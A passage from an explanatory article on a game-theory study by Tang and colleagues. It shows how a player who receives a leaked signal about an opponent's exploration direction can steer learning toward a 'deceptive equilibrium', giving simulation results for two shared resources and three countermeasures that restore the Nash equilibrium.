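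With more than two players, the bias affects only the victim whose direction leaks, because the other players' directions are independent of the signal. Those players may still change their actions in response to the victim.

### A test with two shared resources

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two players who divide their demand between two shared resources. Each player's cost includes a charge for congestion, which rises when both use the same resource, and a penalty for exceeding a reference level. The deceiver received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and used c = 0.8. Over 300 simulated runs, the average actions approached the deceptive equilibrium.

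| | Victim's demand | Deceiver's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.67 and 2.00 | 2.67 and 1.00 |
| Deceptive equilibrium | 0.48 and 1.44 | 2.76 and 1.26 |

The victim used less of both resources and the deceiver used more. The deceiver's cost fell by about 1.15, and the victim's, calculated with the paper's cost formula, rose by about 0.77.

### Breaking the correlation

The bias disappears if the signal has no correlation with the direction that the victim uses in the same round. Tang and colleagues simulated three ways to achieve this:

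- The deceiver receives each signal one round late.
- After the leak, the victim secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse its direction.
- After the leak, the victim draws a new direction.

In all three cases, the players again approached the original Nash equilibrium. Reversing or redrawing the direction works only if the leak happens before the victim acts. But the model also allows the signal to be a measurement of the victim's action, which comes too late for the victim to change direction. The victim would then have to ensure that the deceiver commits to its own action before it can use the measurement. Tang and colleagues leave a detailed study of defences to later work.
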